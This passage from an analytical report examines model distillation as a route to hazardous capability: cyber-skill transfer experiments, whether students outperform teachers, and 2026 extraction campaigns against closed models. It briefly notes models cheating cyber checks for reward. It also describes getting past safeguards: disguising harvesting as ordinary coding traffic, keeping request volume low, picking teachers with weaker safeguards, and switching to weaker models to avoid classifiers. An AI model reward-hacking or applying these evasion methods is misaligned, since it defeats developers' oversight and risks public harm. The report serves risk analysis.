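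Lbath and colleagues trained each student on a single Nvidia H200 chip, which an individual can rent, whereas Yang and colleagues used 256 chips. Collecting the data may be harder than training for someone who depends on a closed model. Each trajectory takes many requests because the agent usually contacts the model again after every command. If each took 30 turns, 1,194 trajectories would require about 36,000 requests, plus those for failed attempts, which is far more than the thousand single answers that were enough in mathematics. But an agent repairing software looks much like an ordinary customer's coding agent, so the content of its requests might not attract attention.

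### OpenAI's comparison of exact and visible reasoning

None of these studies could test how much a closed model's hidden reasoning helps a distiller, because outsiders don't have it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a 20 November 2026 post, describes an internal experiment on that question. The company started each training run from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools. OpenAI then measured how much more cyber capability transferred when the student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

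The training material was harmless in itself. It consisted of the teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO (*OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*). The experiment resembles the chemistry study, in which students became better at hazardous tasks by training on benign ones.

The following results come from press accounts, which give no scores. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests, according to OKDIARIO, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

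OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, and accounts of the result differ. Asianet Newsable reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computing while working on a task. OKDIARIO reports that the student with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest budget tested, and that the other student did better at smaller ones. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on a personal blog, calls the reinforcement learning "lightweight" and reports the advantage without mentioning the budget, which makes the result seem too strong.

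The reversal at small budgets may occur because a student trained on full traces reasons at greater length, which helps if it has room to finish but hurts if it runs out. OpenAI's reported conclusion that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive skill is therefore reasonable for attackers who can use large budgets or who stop after supervised fine-tuning, but weaker for other attackers.

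The experiment also answers a narrower question than whether distillation is dangerous. Let U be the untrained student's score, V the score of the student trained on visible outputs and E the score of the one trained on exact traces. Then

E − U = (V − U) + (E − V)

E − V is the extra benefit of the hidden reasoning, and the press accounts report a result only for this part. V − U is what a distiller gains from outputs that every customer can see. If V − U is large, hiding the traces leaves most of the risk in place, even if E − V is positive. For example, if U is 20, V is 35 and E is 40, perfect protection of the traces would prevent a quarter of the total gain. *CyberForge* suggests that V − U can be substantial for a capable student, although that study tested repairs and used a different teacher.

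OpenAI has an interest in finding that exact traces transfer dangerous skill, because that supports its existing policy of hiding its models' reasoning. It hides the reasoning for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and the same post announces stronger protections against extracting it. O'Shei objects that the policy harms customers, who pay for the hidden tokens and lose what is often the first way to notice that an agent has stopped following instructions.

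The company's interest in the result does not make it false. The company also reported that the advantage disappeared at smaller budgets, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to justify itself, and the fine-tuning result is what one would expect from the earlier work on reasoning traces. But without scores, the student model's size, the number of training examples or the names of the tests, outsiders cannot judge how large the effect was or whether it was due to chance.

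Outside research gives some reason to doubt that hiding traces does much to hinder a distiller who also uses reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, data easily obtained through current APIs can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces. This result is about reasoning in general, so it does not contradict OpenAI's finding about cyber tasks at large budgets. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* reports that published studies conflict on how much distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute, which makes it hard to say how much frontier traces help.

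Researchers without access to OpenAI's models could repeat the comparison with an open-weight teacher that exposes its reasoning, such as gpt-oss. They would train one student on the full traces and another on summaries, then publish both scores alongside that of an untrained student. A third student, trained only on ordinary coding work, would show how much of the gain is specific to security.

### Security skill or general programming skill

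That third student matters because both the visible outputs and the exact traces in OpenAI's experiment included coding work. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code, running it and working out why it behaves as it does, all of which ordinary programming teaches. The benign coding data may therefore have caused much of the gain in cyber skill.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude in *Cyber-Zero* that skill in debugging and completing code does not transfer to security, and their tests provide some evidence for this. They tested open models that other researchers had trained as software-engineering agents. The 32-billion-parameter one solved 12.7% of the security puzzles, while a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter one solved none.

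That conclusion goes too far. The software-engineering agents started from a coding version of Qwen2.5, so the comparison changes the starting model as well as the training. The researchers read the smallest agent's attempts and found that it had basic trouble following instructions, which suggests that narrow training had damaged it. Security training then raised the two agents to 26.3% and 16.7%, close to the 27.9% and 16.8% that the general-purpose models scored after the same training. The coding agents may have had useful skills that they could not use in an unfamiliar format.

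*CyberForge* suggests that a large part of the transferred skill is general. The 12-billion-parameter student improved mainly because it started to test its repairs, a habit that any good programming data would contain. Its training examples were all in C and C++, yet it also improved on vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. The study did not include students trained on ordinary coding trajectories, so it cannot separate general skill from cyber-specific skill either.

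If cyber skill came mainly from security trajectories, a closed model's developer could try to prevent its transfer by closely monitoring that small part of its traffic, and would lose few customers. But if much of the skill comes from general coding work, the training material is the developer's main product, and there is no hazardous category for a classifier to block.

### The distance to a defended network

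Puzzles and repair tasks are small, well-defined parts of a cyber operation. A flaw is known to exist, the model usually has access to the program, and failed attempts have no consequences. In a real intrusion, an attacker has to find a way in, move between systems and avoid detection, and a clumsy attempt may alert someone. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier work in which skill at capture-the-flag tasks transferred poorly to real software. Repair is also a defensive task. It requires understanding a flaw, but *CyberForge* did not test whether its student models had become better at exploiting one.

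Recent tests of closed models suggest what is missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route to the target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. By comparison, the *Cyber-Zero* agents had at most 40 turns per puzzle, and OpenAegis had an hour per flaw.

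GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the more useful result for judging distilled models. A student that nearly equals GPT-5.4-mini at repairs would probably fail on this network too, because a much stronger model did. A model can score well on short tasks and still never complete a long one, because small errors at each step can add up to failure, as they can in a chemical procedure. A student trained on trajectories from GPT-6 Astra might do better, but Astra's successful runs are far longer than any trajectory in the published experiments, lasting for days and using tens of millions of tokens each.

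The AISI network was easier to attack than many real networks. It had automated protection but no human defenders, some security features were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without their safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

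A distilled model could still do harm without completing an operation alone. A competent attacker might use it only to find software flaws and do the rest by hand. A test such as CyberGym is closer to that use than a simulated network is. We do not know how much a distilled model would help such an attacker. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and the academic studies tested their distilled models only as autonomous agents.

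## Whether a distilled model can exceed its teacher

In the cyber experiments, one student nearly matched its closed teacher at repairing software, and OpenAegis outscored the open-weight model that taught it. Whether such a student has exceeded its teacher depends on the comparison. It could outperform any of these:

- The teacher as the public may use it, with its safeguards on
- An older closed model
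- The teacher's full ability in the domain, meaning what the teacher can do when it does not refuse

A distilled model can easily outperform a teacher whose safeguards make it refuse questions. GPT-5 refused so many of Brown and colleagues' hazardous biology questions that random guessing would have scored higher. Any open-weight model that doesn't refuse, distilled from a closed model or not, can win this comparison.

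Outperforming an older closed model is harder, and it is worrying if that model was already dangerous enough to need safeguards. If students cannot exceed their teachers, a developer's test of a helpful-only model also gives a rough upper limit on what someone could gain by distilling that model. The test would be less reassuring if a student could outperform the teacher's full ability.

### A score of 180% in the chemistry study

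When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, the student recovered about 180% of the performance gap on one of the eight weapons tasks. The gap was measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the student beat that model but not necessarily its teacher.

Suppose the untrained Llama scored 1 on this task and Sonnet scored 3. The trained student's score would be

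1 + 1.8 × (3 − 1) = 4.6

Had Opus scored 6, the student would have recovered 72% of the gap between its original score and its teacher's (3.6 of 5 points). It would have beaten Opus only if Opus scored below 4.6. The paper's main text gives no score for Opus, so the 180% figure does not show that the student exceeded its teacher. That figure is also the most striking of eight noisy results, so it is probably too high. The average across all eight tasks was 71.1%, and Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that such students do not yet match frontier models.

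The open-weight student did overtake Sonnet, an older closed model, on one task, less than a year after Sonnet had been state of the art. The researchers had circumvented Sonnet's refusals, so it was performing at close to its full ability. For safety, overtaking Sonnet may matter more than whether the student beat Opus. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if a frontier model is far above a dangerous level of capability, a student could reach that level while still much weaker than its teacher.

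### Averaging out mistakes

A common view, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats, is that distillation puts a ceiling on the student's performance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this for an idealised student with unlimited data. If k experts contribute equally to the data, the student learns the average of their probabilities, and its expected score R is the average of their scores:

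R(student) = [R(expert₁) + … + R(expert_k)] / k

The average of the experts' scores cannot exceed the best expert's score, but the proof that this limits the student assumes that it draws its answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. A student that always picks its most probable answer can exceed the limit. Suppose 60% of the experts' answers to a question are right and the rest are scattered among many wrong ones. A student that draws at random will get the question right 60% of the time, while one that picks the most probable answer will get it right every time. However, picking the most probable answer will always give the wrong result if 60% of the experts' answers contain the same mistake.

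Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the people it learns from by training small chess models on human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when they nearly always picked their most probable move. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the games.

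This mechanism is less useful to someone with a single closed teacher, who could remove much of the same random error by asking the teacher the same question many times and taking the most common answer. A student that outperforms its teacher's typical answer therefore may not exceed the teacher's full ability.

Several teachers could offer a model more than one can, because one may know what another does not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on simulated experts' writing about invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The benefits depended on the experts having different knowledge or making different mistakes.

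Closed models probably only partly meet that condition. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. Their safeguards also withhold similar material. Averaging several teachers' answers cannot restore a fact that all of them leave out, although a student might sometimes infer it from facts they include.

### Weak teachers and identical teachers

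Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed the usual arrangement. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned large models from the GPT-4 family on answers from much smaller ones. They also reported a PGR, but measured it from the teacher's score:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Any positive value here means that the student beat its teacher, whereas in the chemistry study it means only that the student improved.

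Across 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student taught by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and the student recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

Burns and colleagues explain this as the weak teacher bringing out knowledge the strong student already has. The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports, from theory and experiments with language models, that the weak teacher's quality limits the student and that training too long on its answers harms the student. When someone distills a frontier model, the student is usually weaker than the teacher. If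 the open-weight model already had more hidden skill than the closed one, the closed model would not be the main source of the danger.

A student can also outperform a teacher of the same design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained image classifiers, then trained new networks of the same design on the classifiers' outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, one network had an error rate of 17.69% and its student had a rate of 16.69%. On the easier CIFAR-10, five of eight students did better than their teachers and three did slightly worse. Small language models improved only when the training also used the correct next words. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that combining successive generations of such networks worked less well than combining networks trained independently.

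These gains are weak evidence that a distilled model can exceed its teacher on hazardous tasks. The student models in Furlanello and colleagues' study learned from the teacher's full probabilities, on tasks with known answers. Someone who collects text from a closed model usually lacks those probabilities and may have no reliable answers to check against. In the chemistry study, open models that trained on their own answers gained little or got worse.

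### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Reinforcement learning is a more promising way to exceed the teacher because it rewards the student for completing the task, not for matching the teacher's outputs. The student can keep a method that works even if the teacher would not have used it.

In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of open reasoning models, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces brought the largest model, with 253 billion parameters, close to DeepSeek-R1 but not past it. Reinforcement learning on science questions with known answers then took the model past DeepSeek-R1 on the science test GPQA. The reinforcement learning used about 140,000 hours of chip time, roughly 20,000 times as much as s1's training on 1,000 traces. Nvidia did not do the same with the smaller models, partly because early tests suggested that distillation worked better for those.

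Researchers have since combined the two steps. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem and the teacher's probabilities grade every token it writes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, exaggerated this signal. They measured how the teacher's probabilities differed from those of a reference model, usually the student before training, and pushed the student 25% further in the same direction. Leaving out a constant, the student's target is

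log q = log p + 0.25 × (log p − log r)

where q is the student's probability for a reply, p is the teacher's and r is the reference model's. Pushing 50% further could make training unstable.

The table gives average scores in per cent. The two same-size teachers were copies of the student, one trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics and the other in coding. A single student learned from both.

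| Student, teacher and subject | Student before training | Trained on teacher's text | Trained with exaggerated signal | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, same-size teachers, mathematics | 15.4 | 44.3 | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 billion, same-size teachers, coding | 52.4 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| 4 billion, 30-billion teacher, mathematics | 15.4 | 35.1 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.7 billion, 30-billion teacher, mathematics | 8.8 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 59.7 |

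The student outscored its same-size teachers by less than two points, and neither student came close to the larger teacher's score. No student trained only on text outscored its teacher, and text is usually all a distiller can collect.

Two later papers report students that outperformed larger teachers in mathematics. *Dr. OPD* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter student's own successes and failures to decide which of its 4-billion-parameter teacher's signals to follow, and the student beat the teacher. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports an average score of 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter student and 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. That teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the difference in total size overstates its advantage. In both papers, ordinary on-policy distillation left the student below its teacher.

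Other results are less useful to a distiller or less encouraging. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) brought students close to or past their teachers in four pairs of models, but their method needs the teacher's internal states, which an API does not provide. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found no clear benefit from combining on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning as two separate objectives. In one comparison, the combination scored about 0.9 points lower than distillation alone. The paper's own method, which uses the teacher to adjust the reinforcement-learning signal, did better than both.

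Students can therefore exceed their teachers' scores on mathematics, coding and science questions. The teachers in these tests were open models, and most of the methods used information that developers of closed models withhold. Nvidia's approach is more relevant to the threat because it needed only the teacher's text and a way to recognise correct answers.

### What limits a student in hazardous domains

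Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the student never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nvidia's developers gave their model 16 attempts per question. With 16 attempts, a student that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of producing at least one success to learn from, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. The student's pre-training therefore limits which tasks it can improve on.

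*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning stays within the original model's reasoning ability, whereas distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns. If so, a closed teacher could still matter even when the student surpasses it through reinforcement learning, because distillation would increase the range of tasks the student could solve. But a stronger teacher is not always better. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that traces from DeepSeek-R1 often did little for a 3-billion-parameter student.

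Missing facts are a separate obstacle. A reward can show that an attempt failed, but it doesn't supply the fact the student needed. The student can sometimes discover that fact by trial and error, but only if it can make many attempts and each one is scored reliably.

A student is more likely to surpass its teacher in cyber operations than in wet-lab biology, because many cyber tasks can be checked quickly and automatically. A laboratory experiment may take days or weeks and can fail for reasons unrelated to the instructions. A language model could grade the written instructions instead, but the judge in the chemistry study missed about half of the planted mistakes. Suppose that 10% of a student's answers are right, and a judge accepts all of these and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would accept 10 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so more than 80% of the rewards would go to wrong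 answers. Cyber checks can also fail, because a model may cheat and be rewarded without doing the task as intended.

OpenAegis is the closest public example of a student outperforming its teacher on a potentially hazardous task. It beat its main teacher, GLM 5.2, by almost 15 points at reproducing known software flaws. But GLM 5.2 had a written procedure to follow when it produced the training data. If it took the test without that procedure, its score understates its full ability. The software around the model may also explain part of the difference.

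No public study appears to show an open-weight student surpassing a closed teacher's full ability in chemical, biological or offensive cyber work. The best student in *CyberForge* came close to its teacher, but only at repair, a defensive task. The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that a student cannot surpass its teacher. A proper test requires a version of the teacher that does not refuse, and developers of closed models rarely give outsiders access to one.

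## Extraction campaigns observed by developers and governments

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three US government agencies reported campaigns to collect models' outputs, and attributed most of the campaigns to Chinese AI companies. They usually measure a campaign in exchanges, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Unlike the researchers in the experiments, who chose the teacher, the student and the data, developers can see only the requests that reach their closed models and must infer who sent them and why.

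### From February to June 2026

OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo on 12 February accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused other Chinese model providers and university laboratories in the memo. Google reported over 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning traces but, according to CNAS, did not explicitly identify who was responsible.

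On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported activity on a much larger scale. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions, which it based on technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and on the timing of MiniMax's product plans. In some cases, other companies, which Anthropic did not name, had seen the same actors.

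Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of a campaign larger than the other three combined. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank. SCSP describes all of Anthropic's counts as allegations that no independent party has verified.

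### The September disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Anthropic had already accused four of them. The table combines Anthropic's three disclosures and shows who else has accused each company. "US agencies" means the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

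| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Also accused by |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April–5 June); over 151 million (May–July) | US agencies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million (reported in February); over 23 million (May–July) | OpenAI, US agencies |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million (reported in February); no later count | US agencies |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 (reported in February); over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | OpenAI, US agencies |
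| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | US agencies |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | – |
| SenseTime | No count | – |
| StepFun | Not accused by Anthropic | US agencies |

Adding these counts together would be misleading. Alibaba's two periods overlap, and the others range from two weeks to three months. Many exchanges also had purposes other than collecting training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as its own model's work and saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software. The number of new training examples may therefore be far lower than the number of exchanges. But the counts leave out data that a company obtained from others, such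 as the transcripts of users' conversations with Claude that SenseTime bought.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued an advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA lists in its *News & Highlights* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but do not claim that the government directed them (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

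The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used, and some of the details are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, though the agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These problems cast more doubt on the lists than on the general accusation, which other evidence supports.

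On 30 September, OpenAI reported an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The earliest activity was in the first week of July, and on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users. It later linked over 15,000 users to similar activity and fully disrupted the group by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all of it.

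The numbers refer to attempts, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Independent researchers had shown in July that outsiders could extract hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so some of the attempts could have worked. Even if only one in ten did, the operators would have obtained more traces in those two days than the s1 team used for training.

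### Denials and outside confirmation

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations several times. In April, its embassy in the United States called a White House memorandum on the subject "pure slander" (PC Gamer). After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. By 18 September, China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment after the advisory.

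Chinese officials responded somewhat differently in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes a July meeting in Chengdu at which US officials raised the issue. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

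In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later, the US agencies said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot's denial and the agencies' statement could both be technically true, since a company can train a model partly on another model's outputs without considering the result a distilled model. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without seeing Moonshot's training data.

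The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's complaint with its $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether the campaigns happened.

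Most of the companies have been named by more than one accuser. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies have all named Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic and the agencies both name Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, while StepFun, Xiaomi and SenseTime each have a single accuser. This agreement is weaker confirmation than independent findings would be, because the accusers share information. Anthropic passes technical evidence to other developers and to the authorities, and OpenAI shared its findings through government channels. The agencies probably did not rely on one company alone, since their list covers models from four developers. Some of the periods they describe also differ from Anthropic's. For example, they date Alibaba's activity to late 2025, whereas Anthropic's counts cover the spring and summer of 2026. The agencies' account therefore supports the claim that Alibaba distilled Claude, but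 not the figure of 151 million exchanges.

The best confirmation independent of the accusers comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. This shows that Alibaba trained models on the outputs of an American competitor, OpenAI, but Anthropic's accusation concerns its own models and a later period. Reuters also cites one person who said that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

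OpenAI's claim about Moonshot has the least published support. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for it. Developers have reason to withhold technical details that could help others avoid detection, but outsiders then have to take the attribution on trust. Overall, there is strong evidence that several Chinese companies trained on American models' outputs, but weaker evidence for particular counts and for which company did what.

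### What the companies wanted

The campaigns mainly targeted commercially valuable skills. Anthropic's February report lists reasoning, coding and tool use as the main targets, along with data analysis and computer vision in Moonshot's case. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censorship would allow. Alibaba's larger campaign collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on software engineering and other long tasks, and Anthropic says Alibaba used this reasoning to train three generations of Qwen.

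The agencies' lists are broader but similarly commercial. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of collecting legal writing, creative writing and agentic skills, Alibaba of collecting customer-service dialogue, and StepFun of collecting coding and agentic functions.

These commercial targets still matter for cyber risk. In *CyberForge*, a student model improved at repairing vulnerabilities partly by learning to test its own work, which any good coding agent can teach. A company that collects millions of coding sessions could therefore improve its model's cyber skill even if it wasn't trying to.

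According to Anthropic, Zhipu ran a campaign to extract cyber skills from American models before it released GLM 5.3. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag puzzles, then collected solutions from the top model of another American developer, which Anthropic does not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because its cyber safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says they chose the other two models specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

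This campaign is the closest in these disclosures to the threat of distilling a closed model for a hazardous skill. Its method resembles the academic experiments in which a teacher model solved puzzles and a student model trained on its work. Zhipu also publishes open-weight models, including GLM 5.2, the teacher of OpenAegis, so others could download the weights and use any skill its models gain.

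The evidence comes only from Anthropic, which gives no separate count for the cyber campaign and does not report whether GLM 5.3 improved as a result. Zhipu's purpose is uncertain. Capture-the-flag puzzles involve offensive techniques, but companies also use them to train defenders and advertise their models' ability.

### No reported harvesting for biology

None of these disclosures describes anyone collecting a closed model's outputs to build a model with biological skill. Anthropic's September report includes five biology cases, and in all of them researchers used Claude directly, for help with tasks such as planning studies, analysing data and drafting grant applications. Some of the work concerned dangerous viruses. In one avian influenza project, the user relied on Anthropic's weaker models because Anthropic's classifiers block such research on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated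 that Claude gave this user limited help, and it did not conclude from the five cases that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

The disclosures also do not describe harvesting by a criminal or terrorist group. Nearly all the harvesters they name are companies; the main exceptions are the university laboratories in OpenAI's memo. Anthropic does describe criminals and suspected state spies who used Claude for cyber attacks, but they too used it directly. One possible reason no such group appears among the harvesters is that a group that can already get useful help from the closed model has little need to spend time and money training another.

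Such a group could also escape notice. Anthropic says distillation campaigns differ from ordinary use in their high volume of repetitive requests concentrated on a few skills. Someone who wants a single hazardous skill might never reach that volume. The chemistry study used 5,000 answers, which Alibaba's campaign could have collected in about two and a half minutes at its peak of nearly three million exchanges a day.

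Small collections do happen. In a November 2024 paper cited by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and using those to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers had no reason to hide their method and published it. Someone who wanted a weapon would not publish, so the lack of a known case of distillation for that purpose is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

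### How much the students gained

Developers can count requests, but they cannot see how much a competitor's model improved. The quantity of interest is

effect of harvesting = S_with − S_without

S_with is the score of a model trained with the harvested data, and S_without is the score of the same model trained identically but without that data. Anyone can measure S_with once the company releases its model, but measuring S_without would require a second model that probably doesn't exist.

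Outsiders cannot create it without the Chinese developer's base model and training data, and CNAS adds that the harvested data is scattered among the American companies that hosted the teacher models. Even with the base model and all the data, training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, according to an Epoch AI projection, over $1 billion by 2027. The result might also become outdated quickly, because companies now use closed models to clean data and grade answers as well as to supply examples.

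A fair comparison would also have to specify what replaces the harvested data. A company that lost access to Claude would probably use an open-weight teacher or its own model rather than train on less data. The largest student in *CyberForge* could have made nearly half its gain by training on its own successful attempts, so comparing it only with the untrained model would overstate the closed teacher's contribution.

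Benchmark scores do not show the effect of distillation either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if coding skill is easier to extract, but Chinese developers may instead have put more effort into skills with economic value.

The timing gives little support to the claim that distillation was the main reason Chinese models caught up. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the earliest campaigns to at least late 2024 and say that more companies joined during 2025. The gap therefore closed mostly before the known campaigns and widened while they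 were under way. Distillation could still have had a large effect, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened more without it.

Those who believe the effect is large mainly cite the companies' effort. CNAS argues that the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they brought no benefit, and the agencies infer from their scale and sophistication that distillation is central to the companies' work. The effort is good evidence that the companies expected to gain something, but it does not show how much they gained, and some of it went into serving customers and writing software. CNAS adds that some Chinese researchers have said their industry relies on shortcuts, and that China has relatively few firms selling expert-made training data, which may make developers more dependent on foreign models.

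Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that a third of this would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. Dividing the exchanges equally also overstates DeepSeek's share, which was less than 1%. At Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, that share would be roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

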